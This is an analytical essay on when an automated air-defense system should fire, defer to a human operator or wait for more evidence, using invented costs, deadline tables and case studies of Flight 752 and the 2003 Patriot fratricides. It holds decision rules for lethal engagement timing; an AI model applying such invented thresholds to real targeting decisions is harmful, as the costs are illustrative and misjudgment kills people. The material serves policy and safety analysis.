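| Within 85.6 s | 2 | 0.09 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| From 85.6 to 96.7 s | 1 | 0.30 | 3.9 | 2 | 5.9 |
| After 96.7 s | 0 | 1.0 | 16.7 | 0 | 16.7 |

Firing at once has an expected loss of 8. Deferring is better if the answer comes within 96.7 seconds, and much worse if it comes a second later. The last row leaves out the operator's errors because an order that arrives too late has no effect, whether it is right or wrong.

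The thresholds derived earlier treated d as fixed, but here it rises in steps, taking three values within 97 seconds. If nothing else is waiting, d is the same whether the operator takes 10 seconds or 80. Rushing the operator to decide before 85.6 seconds would gain nothing on this contact and might cause mistakes.

#### Measuring the step

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, found the same stepped shape in a simulated factory conveyor, where a decision about each part had to arrive within 400 milliseconds. Once the delay exceeded that deadline, the quality of the decisions made no difference.

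Their main experiment, which used a first-person shooting game, offers a way to measure the two parts of d. A scripted player with perfect information played once without delay and once waiting before every move for as long as a slower, learned player would have taken. The drop in the script's accuracy was the loss from delay. The gap between the delayed script and the learned player was mostly the loss from worse decisions. On one computer, each loss was between 6 and 9 percentage points of shooting accuracy. On a second computer with more accurate timing, the loss from delay disappeared and the loss from worse decisions remained.

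An air defense exercise could use this method. The organizers know what every contact is, so they could replay each engagement afterward with the correct order given at the moment the operator answered. Any extra missiles that got through would be due to delay, and the rest of the operator's losses to error.

Measured delay depends on when the clock starts. *Late but Valuable* (2026) tests language models that can answer either quickly or after extra reasoning. In one test, which timed answers from the moment the request went out, the median quick answer took 0.88 seconds. A separate test started the clock when the evidence first appeared, so it also counted the time requests spent waiting to go out. The median in that test was 4.6 seconds, and only 21 of 600 quick answers met a limit of 2.1 seconds. In the missile example, the 96.7 seconds start at detection. If the system takes 40 seconds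 to build a track and decide that it is unsure, the operator has 56.7 seconds left.

#### Slow answers and average answers

Nobody knows in advance when an operator will answer, so d has to be the cost of deferral averaged over the possible response times. Using the average response time instead can give the wrong decision. Suppose one operator always answers after 90 seconds, and another answers after 30 seconds half the time and after 120 seconds the other half. The second is faster on average, at 75 seconds. But deferring to the first costs 5.9, while deferring to the second costs 2 half the time and 16.7 the other half, for an average of 9.4. The system should defer to the slower operator but fire rather than defer to the faster one.

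Deferral can still be worthwhile when many answers arrive too late. If all the timely answers arrive within 85.6 seconds, deferring on this contact is worthwhile as long as no more than about 41% of answers are late. If the timely answers all arrive in the last eleven seconds before the deadline, the limit is about 20%.

#### Firing two at once

A battery that has lost the time for a second attempt can launch two interceptors together. According to military experts consulted for Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, air defense forces commonly fire two missiles before checking the result. In the example, this would bring the leak probability back to 0.09 for any order before 96.7 seconds, removing the first step in the cost. However, the battery would often use an interceptor it did not need. Once an operator has confirmed that the missile is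 hostile, the second interceptor prevents an expected loss of 0.21 × 20 = 4.2. An interceptor was worth 5 in the earlier example of a battery at risk of running out of interceptors, which is more than the loss prevented, so that battery should fire only one.

The figure of 4.2 assumes that the two shots fail independently. If the missile maneuvers in a way that defeats this type of interceptor, a second one adds less. The first step in the cost then shrinks, whether the shots are fired together or one after the other, but the step at 96.7 seconds remains because it comes from losing the only shot.

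### Faster missiles and slower drones

Faster missiles and later detection both bring the steps closer. The same battery would face these deadlines against other invented contacts:

| Contact | Speed | Detected at | Latest order for two shots | Latest order for one shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile in the example | 300 m/s | 36 km | 85.6 s | 96.7 s |
| Same missile, flying lower | 300 m/s | 18 km | 25.6 s | 36.7 s |
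| Missile twice as fast | 600 m/s | 36 km | 27.8 s | 41.7 s |
| Hypersonic weapon | 1,700 m/s | 36 km | Never possible | 6.1 s |
| Slow drone | 50 m/s | 36 km | 638 s | 647 s |
| Same drone, seen late | 50 m/s | 5 km | 17.9 s | 26.7 s |

Doubling the missile's speed cuts the operator's time by more than half, because the interceptor's flight and the 10 seconds from order to launch still take the same time. The fourth row uses Mach 5, or five times the speed of sound. Rice (2022) notes in *Calculating the Probability of Successfully Executing the Kill Chain to Analyze Hypersonics* that a weapon at that speed covers about 1,000 km in under ten minutes. Against this battery, it would leave an operator six seconds, so a deferral would almost always go unanswered. The leak probability of 0.30 is also optimistic at Mach 5, because an interceptor that hits 300 m/s missiles 70% of the time would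 probably do worse against one moving more than five times as fast.

The slow drone gives the operator almost eleven minutes, enough to call an airfield or send a fighter to look. With that much time, d is nearly all operator error. But small drones are hard to see at a distance, and one that the radar picks up at 5 km leaves less time than the missile that flies twice as fast.

A fixed ground target is the opposite extreme. If an attacker is deciding whether a parked vehicle is a missile launcher or a fuel truck, and the vehicle is not about to fire, waiting an hour may do no harm. A constant, low d works well for such targets. If the target can leave, the attacker has a deadline again, as in one of Rice's examples, a terrorist who drives to a restaurant and will be gone after the meal.

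#### Where a saved second helps most

Rice treats an attack as five steps that must all finish within a time window: finding the target, fixing its position, tracking it, choosing how to attack it and engaging it. Each step takes a random amount of time. In the paper's example, the steps average 3, 2.5, 2, 1 and 0.5 minutes, or nine minutes in total. A force needs a window of 12.3 minutes for an 80% chance of finishing. With half that window, Rice's formula gives only a 30% chance.

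Deferral adds a sixth step, human review. If the review takes 1.5 minutes on average, the chance of finishing in time falls from 80% to 70% in the longer window, a loss of one-eighth of the successes, and from 30% to 18% in the shorter one, a loss of two-fifths.

In Rice's analysis, the step most worth speeding up also depends on the time available. With 20 minutes, a small cut to the slowest step, finding the target, helps most. With two minutes, the same cut to the fastest step, engaging, helps more than three times as much as a cut to finding. The timeline gives a simpler example. A unit with commit authority could ready a launcher while the operator is still deciding. If that cut the time from order to launch from 10 seconds to 2, the operator would have 8 more seconds to decide. This hardly matters against the slow drone, but it would more than double the decision time against the hypersonic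 weapon.

### Several contacts, one operator

An operator who can handle one missile in time may not manage four. Suppose four contacts like the one in the example appear together, each 92% likely to be hostile, and an operator needs 30 seconds to judge each. The answers arrive after 30, 60, 90 and 120 seconds, so the costs of deferring are 2, 2, 5.9 and 16.7. The system should defer on the first three and fire at the fourth immediately. With eight contacts, it should still defer on three and fire at the other five. A person can therefore judge a smaller share of the contacts in a larger attack, and friendly aircraft are most likely to be in the air during large attacks.

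*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out the best rule for a similar queue, in which a language model passes questions to human experts. Each waiting question adds a fixed penalty for every round it waits, so the cost of a deferral is the expert's fee plus the penalty for all the extra waiting it causes. The best rule is still a threshold, but the threshold changes with the backlog and the time remaining. If nothing else arrives, adding a fourth question to the queue causes four times as much extra waiting as adding the first. In the paper's tests, a system that ignored the queue did just as well when experts finished each question before the next one came, and much worse when they didn't.

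Their model accounts for delay but assumes that experts are never wrong, while most work on learning to defer allows for expert error but assumes that answers arrive instantly. A model for air defense needs to include both error and delay, as well as deadlines. When the penalty for waiting grows at a constant rate, the order in which similar questions are answered matters little. In missile defense, an operator should usually take the contact with the nearest deadline and skip any whose deadline will pass before an answer is possible.

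### What happens when nobody answers

A deferral rule is incomplete without a default, the action that follows if no answer comes by the deadline. After the deadline, the cost of deferring is the cost of the default. The 16.7 in the earlier table is based on a default of holding fire.

The battery could have the opposite default and fire if it has heard nothing by 85.6 seconds. It would still have time for two shots, and its expected loss would be 8, the same as if it had fired immediately. For the operator who answers after 30 seconds half the time and 120 seconds the other half, the cost of deferring falls from 9.4 to 5. With this default, deferring on this contact never has a higher expected loss than firing immediately, because the worst outcome is that the battery fires 85 seconds later. (The comparison leaves out any better evidence that arrives in the meantime.)

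Firing by default isn't right for every contact. Once there is no time left to ask, the choice is again between engaging and holding fire, and the single threshold applies. With these costs and two shots available, that threshold is a probability of about 0.85 that the contact is hostile. If the probability is 80%, the expected loss is 14.6 from holding fire and 20 from engaging, so the default should be to hold fire.

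This calculation assumes the system's probabilities are accurate, so an overconfident system would fire by default too often. When the system fires by default, a person has also authorized the shot only in advance, by approving the rule. Rules of engagement may forbid that, in which case the cost of a late answer is 16.7, however good the argument for firing.

Designers of other automated systems also have to decide what happens when a person doesn't respond in time, though with less at stake. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for AI agents that need human approval for some actions, gives every request to a person a deadline and applies a "safe default", set beforehand by policy, if the request times out. In an office, the safe default is usually to do nothing. A battery facing a contact that may be either a cruise missile or an airliner has no safe default, because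 holding fire could let a missile through and firing could destroy an airliner.

### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that American forces were using, then put its air defenses on their highest alert because it expected retaliation. About four hours later, a missile operator near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, the airliner mentioned earlier, minutes after it took off. In this case an operator referred the question to a command center, rather than a machine referring it to an operator, but the deadline and the default worked in the same way.

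Iran's official account, given in its Civil Aviation Organization's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) and a final report from 2021, is that the missile crew had moved its launcher and failed to realign it to north, so its display was off by about 105 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport to the southeast appeared to be coming from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. The operator detected it at 06:13:56 and reported it to the coordination center 23 seconds later, but the message did not get through. The operator heard nothing back and fired 20 seconds after trying to report. A second missile followed 30 seconds after the first, while the aircraft was still flying.

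The written default was to hold fire. According to Iran's Civil Aviation Organization, an operator who could not reach the center was not authorized to fire without an order. Nothing in the account suggests that the equipment enforced this rule.

Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, does not fully accept Iran's account. Global Affairs Canada found nothing to contradict the claim that the operator mistook the airliner for a threat and fired without approval, but could not confirm that the call took place. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) calls the Iranian scenario plausible but adds that Iran provided no evidence for it. The Canadian government also objects to the focus on one operator, because the operator's commanders should have noticed such a large misalignment. Nine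 other flights had left the same airport that morning, four of them after Iran says the launcher moved, and each was a chance to compare the display with a known aircraft.

If the call did fail, congestion is a likely reason. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the force responsible, suggested that the network was clogged or jammed. Global Affairs Canada found no evidence of jamming, and thought the communications system or the people at the command post might have been overloaded. The request may never have reached anyone, whereas in the queue example the answer about the fourth contact came too late.

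An answer would have been very valuable. The defense publisher Janes pointed out that the coordination center had cleared the flight to leave, so it might have recognized the error.

Hajizadeh said the operator had ten seconds to decide. The official timeline gives somewhat longer, with 43 seconds from detection to launch, 20 of them after the call. The launcher was a Russian-made SA-15 with a range of 12 to 16 km, which a cruise missile flying at 300 m/s would cover in 40 to 53 seconds. An operator who believed a cruise missile was coming could reasonably have thought that time was nearly up. But a Boeing 737 climbing after takeoff flies at roughly half that speed, and experts told the Canadian investigators that the misalignment should not have affected the operator's reading of the aircraft's speed or climb. An accurate speed reading would have been evidence against a cruise missile, and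 would also have meant there was more time to decide.

The invented costs show roughly how sure the operator would have had to be that the contact was not an airliner. If the cost is scaled by the number of people on board, as it was for flight 655, shooting down an airliner carrying 176 people costs 8,800. If letting a missile through costs 20, firing without an answer has the lower expected loss only when the chance that the contact is such an airliner is below about 0.2%. If the missile would do ten times as much harm, the limit rises to about 2%. Few operators next to a working international airport could be that certain from a radar display.

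The case also affects how d should be calculated. Under Iran's written rule, an unanswered call about an airliner has a cost of zero, because the crew holds fire, which is correct. If there is a 1% chance that the crew will fire anyway, the expected cost of the call is 88.

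## When waiting for more evidence is worth its cost

A system that is unsure about a contact can look again instead of asking an operator. After each observation, it can either stop and act or look again. Looking again mostly takes time, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the decision by more than the delay harms it.

### The value of one look

Suppose a contact is 85% likely to be hostile and 15% likely to be friendly, with invented costs of 100 for fratricide (C_F) and 20 for a missed threat (C_M). The expected loss is 15 for firing now and 17 for holding fire, so a system that must decide at once fires.

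Suppose the sensor can take one more look, and that it reads "hostile" for 80% of hostile contacts and 10% of friendly ones. Among 1,000 contacts like this one, the readings would divide as follows:

| Reading | Hostile contacts | Friendly contacts | Chance of hostile | Best action | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hostile" | 680 | 15 | 0.98 | Engage | 15 × 100 = 1,500 |
| "Friendly" | 170 | 135 | 0.56 | Hold fire | 170 × 20 = 3,400 |

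The total loss of 4,900 is 4.9 per contact. The look cuts the expected loss from 15 to 4.9, so it is worth 10.1. The battery no longer fires on 135 friendly aircraft, which reduces the loss by 13.5 per contact, but it lets 170 hostile aircraft through, which adds 3.4.

Another look has no value if its result can't change the action. If the contact were 99% likely to be hostile, a "friendly" reading would lower that only to 96%, and the battery would still fire.

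The price of the look depends on where it falls in the engagement timeline. In the earlier missile example, an order within 85.6 seconds left time for two shots and an order within 96.7 seconds left time for one. A look that ends before the first of these limits is free. If it uses up the time for the second shot, the leak probability rises from 0.09 to 0.30. That matters only for the hostile contacts that the battery still fires on after the look, which are 68% of the total:

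0.68 × 20 × (0.30 − 0.09) = 2.9

Waiting is still better by about 7. If the look uses up the time for both shots, the expected loss from waiting is 0.68 × 20 × (1 − 0.09) = 12.4, which exceeds the value of the look, so the battery should fire at once. But a battery that has run out of time also can't shoot down a friend, which offsets 1.5 of that loss and leaves waiting worse by only 0.8.

### Wald's test

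The standard method for a longer series of looks comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who developed it during the Second World War. A US Navy captain had complained that firing trials of a fixed length wasted ammunition, because a seasoned officer could often see the result after a few hundred rounds. Wald's sequential probability ratio test multiplies together the likelihood ratios of all the observations so far and stops when the product is high enough or low enough. Koch, Haschke and Malone (2004), in *Markov Sequential Pattern Recognition*, apply it to sensors that recognize moving targets by their sound. For a hostile or friendly contact, the rule is:

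- declare "hostile" when the product is at least (1 − β) ÷ α
- declare "friendly" when the product is at most β ÷ (1 − α)
- look again in between

Here the designer tolerates declaring a share α of friendly contacts hostile and a share β of hostile contacts friendly. If both are 1%, the limits are 99 and 1/99. In the example above, each "hostile" reading multiplies the product by 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8, and each "friendly" reading multiplies it by 0.2 ÷ 0.9 = 0.22. Three "hostile" readings in a row end the test, as do four "friendly" ones. Contacts with mixed readings get more looks. Of all tests with the same error rates, this one needs the fewest looks on average.

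α and β are error caps, so they imply costs in the same way as Ralston's 1% limits. A designer who knows the costs can derive the limits from them instead. If every look costs the same and there is no deadline, the best limits stay fixed however long the test has been running.

### How a deadline narrows the zone

A deadline changes that result. In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu attach a small penalty to each look and a further penalty to running out of time. The decision maker may know only the probability of each possible deadline. They prove that another look is worthwhile only within a single range of probabilities for the hypothesis being tested, and that this range never widens from one step to the next and eventually vanishes. At any given level of certainty, a later look carries a higher risk of missing the deadline.

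The one-look example behaves in the same way:

| What the look uses up | Look again when p is | Fire at once from p = |
|---|---|---|
| Spare time only | 0.38 to 0.96 | 0.96 |
| The second shot | 0.44 to 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Both shots | Never | 0.83 |

A battery close to its deadline should fire on weaker evidence than the same battery with a minute to spare. Hitting a friendly aircraft would be just as bad in both cases, but the battery close to its deadline no longer has time to gather better evidence and act on it.

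In Frazier and Yu's simulations, greater uncertainty about the deadline makes it best to decide earlier, because time might run out at any of several moments. A battery that can measure a contact's speed and range more precisely can therefore wait longer, even if the measurements don't help identify whose aircraft it is.

Their proof also holds only if the deadline becomes more likely as time passes. A contact that might be either a fast missile or a slow drone violates this condition. If it has not arrived in the time a missile would take, the battery probably has several minutes left, so another look may be worthwhile again even if it had earlier stopped being so.

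Another condition is that missing the deadline costs at least half as much as a wrong answer. If it costs less, the zone can widen over time, because missing the deadline is better than guessing. This can happen in air defense when the default is to hold fire, since running out of time on a friendly aircraft then does no harm. In Frazier and Yu's model, either answer ends the test, but a battery that holds fire can keep watching and still fire before the deadline. The upper limit needs the most care because only firing is final.

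The time a look takes may be uncertain, for instance when a battery asks a distant unit what its radar shows. Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025), in *On Cost-Aware Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Random Costs and Action Cancellation*, study whether it helps to abandon a look that is taking too long. Abandoning it makes no difference to the expected total cost if the decision maker learns the cost only after the result arrives. A missile crew can track the elapsed time while it waits, so it may gain from abandoning a slow query.

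### When looks repeat one another

Suppose the first look adds no loss, but a second would use up the time for the second shot. If the first reading is "friendly", the contact is 56% likely to be hostile. This is within the 44% to 92% range where a second look is worthwhile, so the system should look again. Having this option reduces the expected loss from 4.9 to 4.1.

That gain requires the second look to be independent of the first. If the sensor would repeat its first reading no matter what the contact was, the battery would give up a shot and learn nothing. For example, the faulty transponder display on the Gettysburg could have been blank at every query.

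Ressler, Williams and colleagues, in *Bayesian multiple-look updating applied to the SHARP ATR system*, tested repeated looks with an Air Force radar system for recognizing ground vehicles. After each look, the system could classify the vehicle, reject it as unknown or take another measurement, but it had to decide by the tenth look. They treated measurements of a vehicle as independent once the viewing angle had changed by about 0.3 degrees. A radar plane flying past a truck gets that change easily, but an air-defense battery sees an aircraft flying straight at it from nearly the same angle every time, so its repeated measurements may not be independent.

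The team first compared two ways of combining ten looks. When the system declared on 90% of the vehicles it knew, it mistook 8% of unfamiliar vehicles for known ones if it updated the probabilities after each look, and 32% if it used an older method that averaged the match scores. Letting the number of looks vary then improved the results slightly, mostly when the average number was small. But with three looks or fewer, the older method did better if the system had to declare on most vehicles, because probabilities estimated from single looks were noisy. A battery with time for only two or three looks may therefore not get the improvement seen with ten.

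Koch and colleagues model how each reading depends on the one before. Where that isn't enough, they count a series of readings as a smaller number of independent ones. They tested this on clean recordings with a single sound source, which are easier to handle than recordings of a crowded sky.

Albrecht combined repeated looks with the error caps Laine had used. The dissertation compares a hidden Markov model, which treats the looks as a connected sequence, with a classifier that matches them against stored templates. It varies the mix of targets, the correlation between looks and the error in estimating which way the target is facing. The hidden Markov model, the better classifier in the comparison mentioned earlier, met all the commander's limits at more threshold settings across these conditions. This is some evidence that modeling the sequence helps, although the two classifiers differ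 in other ways.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. In the first case, the crew probably had time for another check that would have saved the aircraft. By the second shootdown, commanders had added a delay, but it didn't produce better evidence.

#### The Tornado

On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its computer misidentified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying directly toward the battery. The crew queried the aircraft, received no reply and fired.

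The battery's crew had followed the rules of engagement for self-defense, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the British inquiry. The inquiry found several other causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's transponder had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighboring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.

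The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognizing false alarms.

Hindsight makes another look seem more valuable than it would have been beforehand. The crew didn't know that the contact was a Tornado, and if it had been a missile, a delay might have lost them the chance to fire. The value of waiting has to average over both possibilities, but friendly aircraft were far more common than missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days against nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, the source of the 4,000-to-1 ratio mentioned earlier. At those odds,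 even evidence that is 1,000 times as likely to come from a missile leaves only a 20% chance that the contact is one, which is too low to justify firing under the invented costs. The crew could not have known the final count on the war's third night, but they could have known that many friendly aircraft were flying.

#### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. The batteries could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

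On 2 April, Navy Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back from a mission near Karbala. UPI (2003) reported that his last e-mail home had listed avoiding Patriot missiles among the main concerns of flying over Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's finding that one Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command center, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the operators more confident that they were all seeing the same real threat.

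The operators were treating the reports as independent evidence. With nine friendly aircraft for every hostile one, a hostile aircraft might be eight times as likely as a friendly one to produce a "hostile" reading. Two such readings would make the contact 88% likely to be hostile if their errors are independent, but only 47% if both have the same cause. Hawley attributes the false missile track to electromagnetic interference with the radar, which could plausibly have misled two batteries in the same area.

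Accounts differ on the final order before the missiles killed White. Central Command found that the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. According to Hawley, the officer in charge said "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. If Hawley's account is right, the standby rule had made holding fire the default, and the officer unknowingly changed the default to firing.

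#### The protocol and its successes

The Defense Science Board criticized an operating protocol that was "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software. It thought such a design would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a war with few missiles and thousands of friendly flights. About 60 batteries were deployed and could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen. The Board recommended giving operators more control, repairing the transponder system and providing safe corridors for returning aircraft.

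The automatic mode was designed for a problem in which errors had very different consequences. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that its logic came from Safeguard, an American system from the 1970s for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. A missed warhead could have destroyed a city, and few friendly aircraft would have been near the interceptors, so firing quickly made sense. Patriot works lower down, where contacts are more varied and harder to tell apart.

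But Patriot crews also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. A single failure could have killed more people than both shootdowns together. In 1991, a Scud that a Patriot battery failed to intercept killed 28 soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, more than nine times as many people as the Patriots killed in 2003. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes the 1991 failure to a timing error in software that had run too long without a restart, so a faster decision would not have helped, but the deaths show how much harm one missed missile can do.

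By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 were fratricides. With the invented costs, two fratricides cost 200 and nine missed threats would have cost 180, so never firing would have been slightly better than firing on all 11. If C_M were 25 instead of 20, firing on all 11 would have been better. The crews could also have waited longer before firing. To judge whether they should have, we would need to know how much time remained at each of the nine successful launches. If all nine could have come ten seconds later and still succeeded, waiting that long would have kept the successes and might have avoided at least one of the fratricides.

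### A fixed minimum wait

In April 2026, the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require a pause of at least five seconds for human review before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The proposal would exempt some time-critical defensive systems and let commanders waive the pause when a mission required it, provided they notified Congress. Current Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but sets no minimum review time.

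ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* explains the choice of five seconds. Studies of drivers taking over from automated cars suggest that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that extra time stops helping much after about seven. The comparison is imperfect because a driver can look at the road, whereas a missile operator must judge an aircraft from symbols on a screen. ARI also cites research on combat identification in which ten-second delays in updating positions made identification worse.

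#### What the wait assumes about costs

Setting a minimum wait means assuming that, for every contact the rule covers, what a person can learn in five seconds at least makes up for the harm the delay causes. In the missile example, this is easily true for most of the timeline. If the system recommends firing 40 seconds after detection, waiting until 45 seconds does no harm, but if it recommends firing at 82 seconds, the wait uses up the time for the second shot.

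In that second case, the costs determine how often the operator must catch a friendly aircraft for the wait to be worthwhile. Suppose the contact is 95% likely to be hostile, and the operator never blocks a shot at a real threat. Losing the second shot adds an expected cost of 0.95 × 20 × 0.21, or about 4. If the operator can catch one in ten friendly aircraft in five seconds (an invented rate), the wait is worthwhile only if C_F is at least 800, or 40 times C_M. If the operator can catch half, C_F needs to be only eight times C_M. The same five-second rule can therefore imply very different values of C_F, depending on the timeline and on how much the operator can see.

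For the hypersonic weapon in the earlier table, the last useful order came 6.1 seconds after detection. A five-second wait would leave the system 1.1 seconds to recognize the threat and recommend firing.

#### The case for a fixed wait

An optimal stopping rule relies on the system's own probabilities, so it works worst when the system is overconfident. Suppose the system rates a contact at 0.99 when the true probability is 0.70. It calculates that another look isn't worthwhile and fires, and the true expected loss is 30. One free look of the kind in the first example would have reduced that to 5.8. A fixed wait applies however confident the system is, so it gives the operator a chance to notice an error that the system can't detect.

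A fixed wait is also easy to check. An inspector can measure five seconds from a log, but would need the costs, the probabilities and the engagement timeline to judge whether a crew waited for the best length of time. A fixed wait would also counteract training like the Patriot crews', which rewarded speed even when it was not needed. ARI presents five seconds as a minimum, and the armed services could require longer waits where there are many civilians or where one type of target is easily confused with another.

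#### The case against

Waiting helps only if it brings new information or gives someone time to use information already available. An operator who looks at an unchanged display for five more seconds will probably reach the same conclusion as before. Hawley quotes an Army general who described a Patriot crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A few extra seconds would not by themselves prepare a crew for that minute. If eight contacts appear together and their five-second waits run at the same time, the operator has about 0.6 seconds for each.

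ARI acknowledges that an enemy without such a rule could also act faster, but argues that fast systems such as Aegis and Patriot already leave supervisors a few seconds to intervene. If so, the rule would hardly slow those systems, but it would also give their operators little extra time.

The Tornado case is weak evidence for the proposed five-second wait. ARI says the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, but the British inquiry found that the operator had about a minute to decide. The inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements, so its figure is more credible. A five-second wait would have taken less than a tenth of that minute. ARI concedes that the case doesn't prove the wait would have prevented the shootdown.

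A harder problem is that ARI would exempt systems that protect vehicles from rockets, systems that intercept artillery shells, and "other inbound intercepts". This makes sense when the target really is an incoming weapon, because nobody is on board and its arrival time limits how long the system can wait. But both Patriot crews believed they were intercepting incoming missiles. If the exemption depends on how the system has labelled the contact, it also removes the wait when the system has mislabelled an aircraft as a missile.

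Lawmakers could avoid some of this by tying the wait to the time remaining. A battery would have to keep looking until it either obtained independent confirmation or could wait no longer without losing a shot, with a margin for uncertainty about the deadline. In the missile example, that would allow up to 85.6 seconds instead of five. The system would still calculate the deadline from its classification of the contact, so a Tornado labelled as a missile would get a missile's deadline. Even so, the crew would have had most of a minute to see the aircraft's flight path change.

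## How the costs could be elicited from commanders and others

Nobody appears to have asked commanders for the costs or thresholds in an abstention rule and published the results. Ralston left the costs to command judgment, and Mindrup used costs supplied by a single expert. Kerns (2007), in *Automatic Target Recognition User Interface Tool*, built a spreadsheet that helps Air Force users compare five recognition algorithms. One suggested output was a table of costs, but Kerns set it aside because such costs are subjective, vary widely between users and may be hard to agree on.

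Decision analysts do have methods for turning judgments like these into numbers, and researchers have tried some of them on officers for related questions.

### Asking when to fire

The shortest method is to ask for the firing threshold itself:

> A contact is either hostile or friendly. You must fire or hold fire now, and you can't ask anyone or wait for more information. How likely would the contact have to be hostile before you fired?

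Without the option to defer, firing and holding fire are equally bad at p = C_F ÷ (C_F + C_M). The commander's answer therefore gives the ratio of the two costs:

C_F/C_M = p ÷ (1 − p)

| Stated threshold | Implied C_F/C_M |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.98 | 49 |
| 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 999 |

Small changes in the answer have a large effect on the ratio when the answer is near certainty. Going from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the ratio by 4%, while going from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles it. A commander who answers 95% is treating a fratricide as 19 times as bad as a missed threat, and one who answers 99% is treating it as 99 times as bad, though the two may think they nearly agree. People also like round numbers, so "99%" may just mean "very sure". It helps to repeat the answer as a count, such as "If you fired on 100 contacts like this, five would be friendly.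 Is that acceptable? What about one?"

The interviewer has to rule out deferral explicitly. With the invented costs of C_F = 100, C_M = 20 and d = 10, a consistent commander would fire when the probability that the target was hostile reached 0.83 if forced to choose, and 0.90 if an operator was available to defer to. An interviewer who forgot to say that no operator was available would be told 0.90 and record a C_F/C_M ratio of 9 instead of 5.

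A commander may also answer as if asked how accurate the sensor should be. Suppose a sensor reads "hostile" for 95% of hostile contacts and 5% of friendly ones. If there are nine friendly aircraft for every hostile one, only 68% of the contacts it calls hostile are hostile. A commander willing to fire on that reading alone therefore treats fratricide as at most 2.1 times as costly as a missed threat. Mistaking the 95% for the probability that the contact is hostile would give a ratio of 19.

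The formula can also be used in reverse to check costs that somebody has already supplied. Mindrup's expert rated declaring a friend hostile as twice as bad as declaring a hostile contact friendly. If declarations led directly to action and nobody could abstain, that ratio would justify firing once the probability that the contact was hostile reached 0.67. The expert could then say whether firing on a contact with a one-in-three chance of being friendly is acceptable.

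### Comparing the two errors directly

A trade-off question leaves out probabilities:

> Under one plan, you will lose a friendly two-seat fighter and its crew. Under another, some attack drones will get through to a defended base, one at a time over a year. How many drones would make the two plans equally bad?

Asking for a number of drones gives the cost ratio directly. People can easily tell 19 drones from 99, so this question avoids the crowding near certainty that can occur when they answer with probabilities. The first number an interviewer mentions can pull the answer toward it, so it is better to alternate between low and high numbers, asking about one drone, then 100, then two, then 50.

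The elicited cost depends heavily on how the missed threat is described. In the earlier examples, C_M for the same missile rose from 20 to 200 when a ship's close-in defenses broke. The words "one at a time over a year" also matter, because a commander might otherwise picture 99 drones arriving together in a raid that could destroy the base, which may be far worse than 99 separate misses.

The standard gamble, which health researchers use to value illnesses, puts the chance back in:

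> You can accept one missed drone for certain, or take a gamble with some chance of a fratricide and otherwise no loss. How high would the chance of a fratricide have to be before you preferred the certain miss?

Suppose a commander is asked what chance of fratricide they would accept to avoid a certain missed threat. If the answer is q, then C_M = q × C_F, where C_M is the cost of a missed threat and C_F is the cost of fratricide, and the ratio C_F/C_M is 1/q. Ratios of 5, 19 and 99 correspond to answers of 20%, about 5% and about 1%. A known weakness of this method is that people often gamble to escape a certain loss. A commander who does so will accept a higher chance of fratricide than their other answers would justify, so the ratio will be too low.

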